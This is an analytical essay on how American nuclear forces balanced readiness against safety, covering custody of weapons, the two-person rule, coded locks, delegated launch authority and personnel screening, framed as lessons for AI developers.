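# Incentives and safety culture in nuclear weapons organisations, and what AI developers can learn from them

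## What were nuclear forces asked to prevent?

Nuclear forces are the aircraft, missiles, submarines, warheads and communications with which a state could carry out a nuclear attack, together with the people who run them. Nine states have such forces today. The United States built the first and has published more about its own than any other government, so most of what outsiders know about how these organisations run day to day concerns American bases, missile fields and laboratories. Political leaders wanted the weapons to be ready at very short notice, even after a surprise attack on the leaders themselves. They also wanted them never to go off by mistake or without authority, whether because of a rogue officer, a false alarm or a fire on a runway. Companies that build advanced AI now face a loosely similar pair of demands, so they have reason to study how soldiers, officials and engineers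 dealt with these.

### Three kinds of failure

Unauthorised use is the deliberate use of a weapon without a valid order, for example when a missile crew decides on its own to launch. Mistaken use is use that someone orders or carries out because of a false warning or a misread message. A president might, for instance, retaliate against an attack that a faulty computer had falsely reported. An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended, which could happen if a bomber caught fire and the heat closed a circuit in the warhead.

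The main defences against accidental detonation are engineering and careful handling, while preventing unauthorised use means guarding against people who would choose it. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) describes two such people: someone who subverts the chain of command for private ends, and a field commander who fires in a crisis because he sees no other way to avoid defeat. Psychological screening might catch the first but is much less likely to catch the second, who may be a model officer and think he is doing his duty.

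Mistaken use can happen even when every control on authority works perfectly. A coded lock, for example, doesn't protect against a president who believes a false warning, because the president will send the code.

### The always/never problem

The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this combined demand the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when lawfully ordered and must never work otherwise. Feaver and Geers observe in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures that help with one side of the problem put the other at risk. A lock on a warhead stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if the code never arrives, and an enemy who strikes first will aim at the communications that carry the code. A bomber kept fuelled and armed beside a runway can take off before incoming missiles land, but keeping a nuclear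 weapon next to tons of jet fuel every day, with people working around it, raises the risk of an accident.

American arrangements in Europe around 1960 show how control was traded for speed. The United States had assigned warheads to allied armies and air forces but kept its own custodians beside them, so that no ally could fire without American consent. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes what the custodians could hold back. With a slow system such as the Honest John, a battlefield rocket, the warhead normally stayed in storage. If a commander ordered crews to fit it, the custodian still kept the nuclear capsule or the arming plug, without which it could not explode. Nike Hercules air defence missiles had to be ready sooner, so some stood with warheads already fitted, and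 the custodians kept the arming plug, the motor igniters and control of the firing console. For the Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles, the Defense Department judged that removing a vital part would delay the launch too much and might make the system less safe. Last-moment control of these missiles depended on an agreement between governments and on an American taking part in the launch. The same history states that the need for quick reaction "is not by any means compatible with the requirements for safety".

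A dispute over training concerned the same point. Civilian officials feared an inadvertent nuclear explosion and wanted units to practise with dummy weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that the safety features were adequate and that readiness depended on exercises with real weapons. President Eisenhower sided with the military in November 1960. This account comes from a paper by the civilian agency that lost the argument. Belk passed the paper to the White House in 1961 with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which called it a poor statement of the agency's case.

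Weapons and communications that can survive an attack ease the trade-off, because they let leaders wait and keep the locks on. But such systems are expensive, and Feaver and Geers think that networks able to withstand every worst case would have been unaffordable even if engineers had known how to build them. They also add a third demand to Feaver's original two, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more closely than they control ordinary arms. Some of the measures taken for this made the other two demands harder to meet.

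### Who holds the means of use

Feaver also distinguishes assertive from delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the physical means of using the weapons, for instance by holding the codes or storing warheads away from missiles. Under delegative control, military commanders have everything they need to fire them. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes the two by what happens when the leaders are dead or cut off. An assertive system fails safe, meaning the weapons stay unusable, while a delegative system fails deadly, because whoever has the weapons can still fire them.

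What nuclear forces were asked to prevent is a separate question from who may give the order to launch. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to launch, which is legal and political, from the ability to launch, which is physical. In most nuclear states, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability. During the Cold War, only the president was at the top of the American chain of command, but the crew of a missile submarine could have launched without hearing from Washington.

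Presidents sometimes delegated some authority too. Instructions that Eisenhower approved in 1957 allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons, in specified circumstances, when there was no time to reach the president. Feaver and Geers report that between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations up to seven senior commanders held some such advance permission. They point out that for the arrangement to work after a commander had lost contact with Washington, no lock could block him, and his order had to look valid to everyone below him. This meant he could also make an invalid order look valid, and the safeguard against that was his integrity.

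Narang now thinks the two-way contrast is too rigid, including as he used it in his own earlier work. He argues that every state delegates the ability to use its weapons at some point, and that the useful question is whether it does so in peacetime, early in a crisis, or only after suffering a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that delegating early in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear use that neither side intended. The United States delegated the ability to use a good part of its force even in peacetime. Narang thinks it could do this because it trusted its procedures and its people, though he sees complacency as the danger of such trust.

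### The American cast

Only the president can lawfully order a nuclear attack, unless a president has given others permission in advance. The president's orders go through the secretary of defense to the military commands. For most of the Cold War, the most important command was Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its land-based missiles. Crews under these commands fly, guard and maintain the weapons, and would launch them. Congress controls the money. The weapons laboratories, the oldest of which is Los Alamos in New Mexico, design the warheads. They answer to a civilian agency, originally the Atomic Energy Commission and now the Department of Energy.

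Political leaders, the military and laboratory scientists each exercise some control and are subject to some. Slocombe (2006), a former senior Pentagon official, notes in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that military discipline is one of the main instruments by which civilians restrain the military. He also notes that laboratory scientists, whom political leaders found hard to supervise, gave those leaders a source of advice outside the armed forces. Even a president with sole authority depends on the military for information and for the criteria by which to decide, as CSIS points out in *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*.

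### From civilian to military hands

For a few years the United States had about as assertive a system as one could design. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed forces that would have dropped them did not own any. According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), officers needed a special clearance even to look at the casings.

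The armed services objected at once. In 1948 they argued that command had to run in a single line from the president to the fighting unit, that dividing responsibility for a function between two organisations invites failure through confusion, and that men who would use a weapon in battle needed experience handling and repairing it. The director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. Wellerstein finds a further reason in the journals of the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who thought the officers were far too eager to use the bombs. In the summer of 1948 President Truman refused to transfer them to the military.

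Truman and Eisenhower then gave the military custody of nuclear weapons in stages. In 1950, as war began in Korea, Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs in Britain and on Guam, while the nuclear cores stayed in American vaults under civilian custody. In April 1951 he released a small number of cores for Guam, and Gordon Dean, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, learned of the decision after it was made. In 1953 Eisenhower sent cores to match the parts already on ships and at overseas bases under American control. From 1955 the commission kept custody of only those weapons dispersed to military bases and ships that had yields above 600 kilotons (roughly forty times the Hiroshima bomb), and from 1956 military officers could act as its custodians. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of these larger weapons too. Wellerstein estimates that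 the stockpile grew from about 1,000 bombs in 1953, nearly all in civilian hands, to about 18,000 in 1961, with 90 percent in military hands.

Wellerstein attributes the end of civilian custody to a more dangerous Soviet Union, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new designs that sealed the core inside the weapon. He seems right to add that designers could have kept the core separate if anyone in charge had still cared enough about civilian custody. By the end, civilian custody may not have been worth much anyway. At one storage site in 1950, eleven commission employees worked alongside some 500 military personnel, and by 1951 at least one commissioner was calling the whole idea empty.

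The change affected safety as well as politics. A bomb whose core is in another agency's vault cannot produce a nuclear explosion in a fire, and a rogue crew cannot use it. Once complete weapons stood on alert at military bases, the "never" side of the problem depended on the design of the weapons and on how the military organisations operated.

### Why readiness tends to win

This created what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose rewards differ from the principal's interests and whose actions the principal cannot fully see. A president wants both readiness and safety, and depends on thousands of people he will never meet to provide them.

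A bomber base commander's superiors can measure readiness every day by counting the aircraft fit to fly and timing the crews as they run to them. They have no such measure for the "never" side, because even a careless base nearly always goes without an incident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a maintenance check keeps bombers off alert for some hours each week, and that dropping it raises the yearly chance of a nuclear accident at one base from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A commander who drops the check and stays for two years has a better than 99.9 percent chance of leaving with improved readiness figures and no accident. Across fifty bases and thirty years, however, dropping the check raises the chance of at least one accident from about 14 percent to about 26 percent. This can happen without any commander being reckless, because each one responds sensibly to what his superiors can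 see.

Agents may also want something different from their principals. General Curtis LeMay, who built up Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground". Only the president had the authority to decide whether to strike first.

Measured rewards are only part of what guides people. An incentive is anything that rewards or penalises a person for an action, such as a promotion or a reprimand. A professional norm is a standard to which members of an occupation hold one another, whether or not a superior rewards it. Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people in an organisation treat danger when nobody is checking. For example, a technician might drop a wrench on a weapon casing at three in the morning and see no damage. If reporting it will bring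 an investigation and a black mark, he has an incentive to keep quiet. His fellow technicians may hold to a norm that he should report it anyway. The unit's safety culture shows in what most of his colleagues would actually do, and in how they treat him afterwards.

Scholars disagree about how far good habits can prevent serious accidents in an organisation. A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology with far fewer serious failures than its complexity would suggest. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that complex and tightly linked systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Governments have disclosed no accidental nuclear detonation and no unauthorised nuclear strike since 1945, but skill and luck explain that record about equally well. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from near misses, which are events that could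 have become disasters but did not.

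## How was one person kept from launching?

American nuclear forces guarded against a rogue officer mainly through the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to be present and agree before a critical act. The Air Force applies the rule wherever someone could touch a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls one, not just at launch. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Air Force also built the rule into the launch equipment, so that one person could not physically carry out a launch alone.

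### From the president to a missile crew

A launch order starts with a conference between the president and senior advisers. According to BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), if the conference follows a warning of incoming missiles, the president may get a 30-second briefing and at most six minutes to decide. A discussion about striking first could take hours or days. The president picks an option, with or without asking anyone's advice. The officer in charge of the Pentagon's war room, usually a one-star general or admiral, listens in and asks for the president's identification code, known as the biscuit or Gold Code. Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton each mislaid theirs for a significant time. If the code is valid, the war room sends out a launch order about as long as a tweet.

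The launch order goes to missileers, among others. These officers sit in pairs in underground launch centres and control the Minuteman, the intercontinental missile that the United States has kept in silos since 1962. Each centre has a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. The safe holds a code in a sealed envelope, which the officers compare with the code in the order. Both must agree that the codes match. Each officer then puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel, and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of another launch centre must go through the same steps before the missiles will launch, so a launch takes four officers in two places. Since 1977 crews have also had to dial in an unlock code that arrives with the order.

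The other launch centres serve the "always" side too. In the early 1970s Bruce Blair, a missileer who later became a prominent critic of the command system, worked in a centre that ran 10 missiles and, according to the National Park Service, had backup responsibility for 40 more. Other crews could have launched his centre's missiles if a Soviet warhead had destroyed it or if he had refused to turn his key. A launch takes more than one missileer, but a single refusal probably would not prevent it.

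### Bombers and submarines

Bombers gave commanders more room for error than missiles did. Strategic Air Command could send bombers up on a mere warning, because crews flew to a point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a valid order to go on. Crews would therefore turn back if their radio failed. The drawback was that an enemy who jammed or destroyed the transmitters could have turned back an attack that a president had lawfully ordered. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so all the checking has to come before launch.

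On a missile submarine, the captain and the second in command must both judge the order valid, and the weapons officer must also confirm it. Several crew members keep keys in separate safes. The combinations to some of these safes come with the launch order, so nobody on board knows them beforehand. The Navy was the last service to fit coded controls to all its weapons, in about 1997. For decades before that, it relied on the number of people who would have had to conspire to launch without authorisation. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and submarines were the part of the force most likely to survive a surprise attack, so a code that failed to arrive would have done the most harm there.

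### Locks that need a code

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon or its launcher that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. The earliest were combination locks with three numbers. A later type had five, so that two people could each know half the sequence, with the middle number known to both. Engineers then built four-digit electromechanical switches, later six-digit locks that allow only a few attempts, and eventually twelve-digit locks that disable the weapon after repeated wrong entries.

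Officials wanted these locks partly because so many American weapons were in allied countries, in the custody of a few Americans. They worried most that the governments or generals of West Germany and Turkey might try to take the weapons, and that a Soviet advance might overrun the sites in West Germany. Some also worried about American commanders. General Horace Wade, who served under General Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command, later recalled worrying that Power could, under certain conditions, launch the force himself. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, but not for those elsewhere.

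Military commands resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and because a malfunctioning lock could disable warheads in a crisis. But the locks also benefited the commands. A locked warhead is much less useful to whoever seizes it, so the United States could spread weapons more widely across Europe, making it harder for the Soviets to destroy them all in a strike. Even so, in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield, still had no locks, and fitting them took another two years.

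### The dispute over the zeros

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on the Minuteman force, which grew to 1,000 missiles in his time. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros because it worried that the real codes would not be available when crews needed them. If so, the locks gave no protection against anyone who knew the code.

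The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, which became public in 2014, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Launch centres had a panel with eight thumbwheels for a code, and the technical manual in force in June 1973 had them set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That phrase leaves open whether crews would have changed the code in a war, but the launch checklist had no step for entering one. A crew member turned a switch, which sent whatever was on the thumbwheels towards the missiles. The March 1978 manual has a new step, in which a crew member dials in an unlock code before turning the switch.

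Blair found the reason for the change in Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command wanted to save money by having fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on alert more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. (According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it.) With one officer asleep, the other was in effect alone with the controls. The command's historians wrote that the command therefore needed to end each centre's "independent launch capability". It did this by taking the code out of the centre and sending it with the launch order.

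The Air Force's denial may be literally true, since no crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected instead that Blair had confused permissive action links with other systems for controlling use. This objection affects what to call the device on the panel, and perhaps whether it was the lock McNamara had in mind, but not what a crew could do.

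The official history seems the best evidence, because Strategic Air Command wrote it decades before the argument began. The passage Blair quotes does not mention zeros, but it places the code inside the launch centre, where the crew could use it without anyone's permission. On that evidence, four officers in two centres who agreed to launch before 1977 would have faced no technical obstacle, only the difficulty of finding each other. The technical obstacle came fifteen years after the missile, because the command wanted to cut staff.

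### Who could give the order

All these checks test whether an order is genuine. The war room confirms that the caller is the president, and the crews confirm that the message came through the proper channel. Nobody in the chain is responsible for checking whether the president is sober, well informed or acting lawfully. The two-person rule applies to everyone except the president. In early 2018 the Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that no member of the Cabinet could curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held a hearing on the subject the previous November, the first in Congress for more than forty years.

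The case for sole authority rests largely on the lack of time. Six minutes leaves little time for a vote, and an official with a veto would be one more person an attacker could kill or cut off. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) granted that the launch procedure had important virtues but called for major changes. These were meant to restrain a president who would strike first without apparent cause and to protect one whom events were pushing into hasty retaliation. The argument about time is much weaker for a first strike, because a president considering one may have days.

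During the Cold War, officials feared the opposite danger at least as much, that an attack would kill the president before he could give any orders. Blair (2014) describes secret studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, that concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy both the American leadership and its means of sending launch orders. The advance permission Eisenhower gave senior commanders guarded against this. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and, as Feaver and Geers report, told his defense secretary to brief the commanders so that all were "of one mind" about what the instructions meant.

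The permission spread further than one might expect from the instructions. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of most days. He reportedly passed the authority down to his subordinates, for times when they lost contact with him. Until 1968, a plan called Furtherance also provided, in certain circumstances, for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president was dead or missing. The United States might thus have attacked China for something the Soviet Union had done. In October 1968, President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendations that commanders should be able to respond to one country alone, and should answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

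Feaver and Geers defend advance permission mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. The constitutional line of succession runs from the vice president through leaders of Congress to the Cabinet, and few of these people would know the war plans, even if they were alive and within reach. Passing command automatically to the next surviving officer would be legally doubtful, and could produce several "presidents" if communications came back and failed again. With advance permission, the president keeps the legal authority, can make the terms as narrow as he likes, and can take control back once contact is restored. But Feaver and Geers also point out that nobody can foresee a nuclear war well enough to write precise instructions for it, and that taking authority back during one would be hard. They think the case is stronger for defensive weapons such as air defence missiles, which are useful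 only for a short time and would explode mostly over the United States and Canada.

Secrecy made this hard for outsiders to judge. In 1976 a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had ever delegated the authority. In 1998 the government confirmed that Eisenhower had. The Clinton administration reportedly withdrew the permissions around 1993 but left the accompanying codes in military hands. It is not publicly known whether any such permission exists today.

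### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman crew member at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and won the Distinguished Flying Cross for his service there. During the training he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course. When he got no answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". Hering appealed. The Air Force told a board of inquiry that a crew member had no need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

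Accounts differ on what Hering said. According to General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command when the board ruled, Hering always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the key and reserved the right to judge the order for himself, which would have amounted to a veto. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience. He said he had assumed there were checks on the president's decision and wanted to hear what they were, which would have been a question about how a safety system worked.

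There is a good case for training missile crews to obey launch orders. A missileer underground sees a short coded message and little else. He cannot tell whether warheads are already falling on American cities or whether the president is drunk, so if he refuses, he is guessing. The main reason for having the missiles was the threat of retaliation, which would have been weaker if the Soviet Union had believed that many crews would hesitate. Civilian control also depends on officers neither refusing valid orders nor acting without orders, and an officer who feels free to refuse on his own judgement is not far from feeling free to act without an order.

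American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and the law expects them to refuse a clearly illegal order. Hering told the board that an officer turning the key could not know whether he was keeping that oath. Unlike most soldiers, missileers could see nothing of the situation in which they received an order, so they had to trust that somebody higher up had made sure it was proper, though nobody above them had that job.

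The argument for obedience is strong when an officer is turning the key, but it doesn't show that a trainee shouldn't ask. Answering the question honestly in a classroom would not have delayed any launch. If someone is to question a president's order, it makes more sense for that to be someone senior, who has information that crews lack, and for them to do it before a first strike, when there is time. The discharge also affected other officers, who could see that asking such a question might end their careers. It is impossible to say how many of them had the same doubt and kept it to themselves.

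### What a second person adds

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each member of a crew would act wrongly once in 1,000 chances. If the two are independent, the probability that both act wrongly on the same occasion is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases the second officer simply follows the first. The probability becomes

1/1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) = 0.00005095

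or about 51 in a million. A lapse that happens one time in twenty has made a joint wrongful act about fifty times more likely.

| How often the second officer simply follows | Joint wrongful acts per million chances |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 1% of cases | 11 |
| 5% of cases | 51 |
| 20% of cases | 201 |
| Always | 1,000 |

When individual errors are this rare, nearly all the remaining danger comes from cases where the second officer isn't really checking. Adding more officers does little to help. Three independent officers would act wrongly together once in a billion chances, but if the other two follow the first in the same 5 percent of cases, adding the third officer only lowers the rate from about 51 in a million to about 50.

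One officer in a launch centre may follow the other's lead, because the two differ in rank, have trained from the same checklists, and spend 24-hour shifts together underground. The second launch centre probably helps more than a third officer in the same room would, because its crew is miles away and harder to persuade.

Requiring two officers to agree also makes it less likely that a lawful order will be carried out. If each officer would fail to carry out such an order once in 1,000 times, a system that needs both fails about twice in 1,000. Backup from other launch centres makes up for this. The safety calculation applies only to unauthorised use, because a valid order sent on a false warning reaches every crew at once.

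### When safeguards share a weakness

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly in *Limits of safety* (1995) that organisations managing nuclear weapons are so complex that adding backup safety devices often creates hidden common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards together. He developed the idea in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when American officials were adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks.

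Sagan's simplest example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, is about jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. Beyond some number of engines, the added danger outweighs the added protection. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

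A guard who turns traitor is the equivalent of the exploding engine. Bunn and Sagan (2014) recount in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* how officials assigned more security staff to the residence of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, after death threats in 1984. Two of her bodyguards, one an old favourite and the other newly added, then conspired and killed her. Even two loyal people can share a weakness. A bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part, but a court acquitted him. Screening crews may catch a traitor, but it doesn't stop someone from coercing loyal people by threatening their families.

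Sagan also argues that people, unlike engines, know when they have backups. A guard who believes a colleague is watching may watch less carefully himself, which Sagan calls social shirking. The 5 percent in the calculation above represents a small amount of social shirking.

Backups can also lead people to take bigger risks. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. On the night before the launch, managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, at first wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the critical joint had a second rubber seal behind the first, but the cold had stiffened both seals. Other scholars blame pressure to launch on time, or engineers' gradual acceptance of growing risks. Sagan's interpretation is not obviously better, but it explains why the second seal mattered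 so much in the discussion.

Strategic Air Command made a similar exchange in 1977, when it added a code and in return let one officer sleep. That was probably a good trade because, if Blair is right that crews were already sleeping, the command lost little vigilance and gained a lock that worked.

How far Sagan's argument holds depends on how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the results depend on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the force does best with two guards, at 84 percent, and is useless with six. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The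 force then does best with five guards, at about 92 percent, and declines slowly after that. If the reduction is 5 percent, the force soon gets close to 100 percent as guards are added. Bunn found no public data to show which assumption is right, but he thought Sagan's less plausible because many sites around the world have large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently think the extra guards are worth having.

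Bunn also gives reasons why more guards can help. A very small guard force may have too few people to apply the two-person rule to its own critical tasks. (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.) One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty would make little difference. He suggests measuring the effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, with outsiders designing the exercises because guard forces are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking. The results would probably still overstate the guards' performance, because guards know when a test is under way and are least likely then to leave the watching to someone else.

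## How were people chosen and monitored?

The two-person rule depends on the reliability of the people it pairs. The United States tries to keep unsuitable people away from nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s. The program covers the screening, monitoring and suspension of people who work with the weapons or with the codes and equipment that control them. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022. The department has since been renamed the Department of War, and its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed that version as current in July 2026.

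### From screening to removal

The manual divides jobs that need certification into two classes. People in critical positions, such as missileers, bomber pilots and technicians who replace warhead parts, have access to a weapon or its controls and the technical knowledge to misuse them. People in controlled positions, such as crane operators and many armed guards, have access but not that knowledge. Cooks and clerks on the same base don't need certification.

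A candidate needs a recent security clearance, at Top Secret level for a critical position and Secret for a controlled one. A medical officer reviews the candidate's health records, and the candidate takes a drug test. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. This interview cannot be part of a routine welcome briefing.

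The commander then decides whether to certify the candidate, using what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". The manual lists factors that count for and against a candidate. For example, unexplained wealth and unpaid debts both count against a candidate, though debts count less if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the candidate is paying them off. Candidates must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A commander could probably have used this standard to turn away Major Hering for his question. If the security investigation is still under way, the commander can certify someone provisionally, but two provisionally certified people may not form a two-person team.

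Monitoring begins at certification and lasts as long as the job. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that may affect reliability. They agree to let the commander and medical officer look at their medical, police, employment and credit records. Investigators repeat the security check every five years, and some people who work with launch codes face random lie-detector tests.

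The duty to report on oneself has an exception for victims of sexual assault. They may report the assault confidentially and need only tell the medical officer about any effect on their work. The medical officer can then advise the commander to suspend the person without revealing why. The exception evidently exists because people hide things when the consequences of disclosure are too severe.

If a doubt arises about someone, the commander can suspend them from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend this in three-month steps to a year. The commander must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behaviour until a mental health assessment is complete, and must at least suspend someone after an alcohol-related incident.

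For permanent removal, or decertification, the commander has 15 working days to give the person written reasons, and a more senior official must review the case. If that official agrees, the removal goes on the person's permanent record. Removal is mandatory for drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, failing or refusing treatment for an alcohol disorder, ever having used a drug that can cause flashbacks, and losing a security clearance. It is also mandatory if the commander has lost confidence in the person's reliability, which gives commanders wide discretion. Someone who has lost certification can get it back if the reason no longer applies, but only the head of the service or agency can approve this. After an alcohol disorder, recertification requires treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

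### How many people the programme removed

Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, studied the programme's annual figures for the later Cold War. About 120,000 people held certification in 1975 and about 66,000 in 1990. Each year during this period, commanders permanently removed roughly 2.5 to 5 percent of those certified, for a total of about 66,000 people. Drug abuse was the most common reason in 1975, accounting for more than a third of that year's removals.

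The programme took tens of thousands of unsuitable people off nuclear duty, which could be evidence that it worked. But all of them had passed the initial screening, and many had presumably worked with weapons for some time before anyone acted. The figures also leave out people whose problems nobody noticed.

The programme is much smaller today. According to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, 10,603 people held certification at the end of 2016, with 5,919 in the Air Force, 3,880 in the Navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the Army. This total is not directly comparable with Abrams's, because by then the Air Force was vetting its guards under a separate system called Arming and Use of Force. That system covered another 36,464 people, many at bases without nuclear weapons.

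GAO gave no removal rate for 2016, although the services must report removals to the Pentagon every year. The grounds for removal it listed broadly match those in the manual: medical and mental health problems, debt or unexplained wealth, crime, sexual harassment or assault, drugs, alcohol and security violations.

According to GAO's report, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards in early 2016 whom the programme had earlier removed or turned away, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, could become eligible again. Some had recovered from injuries, and others had been excluded under rules that no longer existed. Poor performance after hypnosis, for example, had once been a possible ground for exclusion. The Air Force was short of guards, so it had a reason to be lenient, but it seems likely that most of these people had never been dangerous.

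### Screening for something rare

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to avoid flagging many harmless people. Suppose a force has 10,000 staff, of whom 10 are dangerous, and a check catches 80 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. It would flag 8 dangerous people and about 300 harmless ones, so about one in 38 of those flagged would be dangerous.

Most flags are false because dangerous people are so rare, even with quite a good check. A commander who treats all 308 flagged people as dangerous will be wrong 97 percent of the time, but one who ignores the flags will leave eight dangerous people at work. The obvious answer is to take flagged people off duty for a short time and look more closely. A second, independent check that is as accurate as the first will clear nearly all of the harmless people, but also one or two of the dangerous ones.

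| Invented example | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 300 | 8 | 2 |
| Two checks, both needed for removal | 9 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| One check, but staff hide problems and it catches only 60% | 300 | 6 | 4 |

The last row depends on how much a false flag harms the person flagged. The check relies heavily on what people tell their commanders and doctors. If a flag means a few hours away from work and no mark on the record, a technician who isn't sleeping has little reason to hide it. If a flag could end a career, 300 harmless people and their friends learn in each round that it is risky to be candid. Dangerous people then become harder to find, because their colleagues are also less willing to report them.

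Under Department of Defense policy (2012), refusing or revoking certification was neither a punishment nor a basis for discipline, and didn't necessarily make someone unsuitable for other work. However, outside advisers to the Pentagon reported in the Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013) that many people of all ranks saw the way the programme was run as a threat to their professional lives. Someone with a long, good record could lose a specialism over an event from many years before, because reviewers sometimes went back as far as early high school.

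### Sprained ankles and eye appointments

In June 2014 retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey delivered the Independent Review (2014), a study of American nuclear forces for the Department of Defense. Their team visited thirteen Navy and Air Force nuclear sites and interviewed people from new recruits to senior commanders. The review covered much more than this programme, but its criticism here was unusually blunt. It concluded that the programme as run was "enormously wasteful, harmful, and does not achieve its intended purpose".

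Commanders were suspending people for a broken finger or a sprained ankle because they thought work might make the injury worse, and for eye appointments because the optician might use drops that make the eyes sensitive to light. At many bases, any off-base medical or dental appointment led to automatic suspension, which neither the Pentagon nor the service headquarters required. The person then had to go back to the medical staff for clearance, which the Defense Science Board said could take three to five days even when there had never been any cause for concern.

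Some people responded by avoiding treatment. The Independent Review found that these were often especially conscientious staff who did not want to leave their team short-handed over a condition that clearly did not affect their reliability. Others claimed to be stressed so that they would be suspended and could avoid alert shifts, which people in the force called "playing the card".

The programme also focused on the wrong risks. In 2010, a Defense Science Board task force asked commanders and programme staff whether they worried more about the effects of a medicine or about stress from work, family and money. They chose stress by a wide margin, and people interviewed for the Independent Review gave the same answer. But most of the effort went into medical records, probably because they can be audited, unlike the state of someone's marriage.

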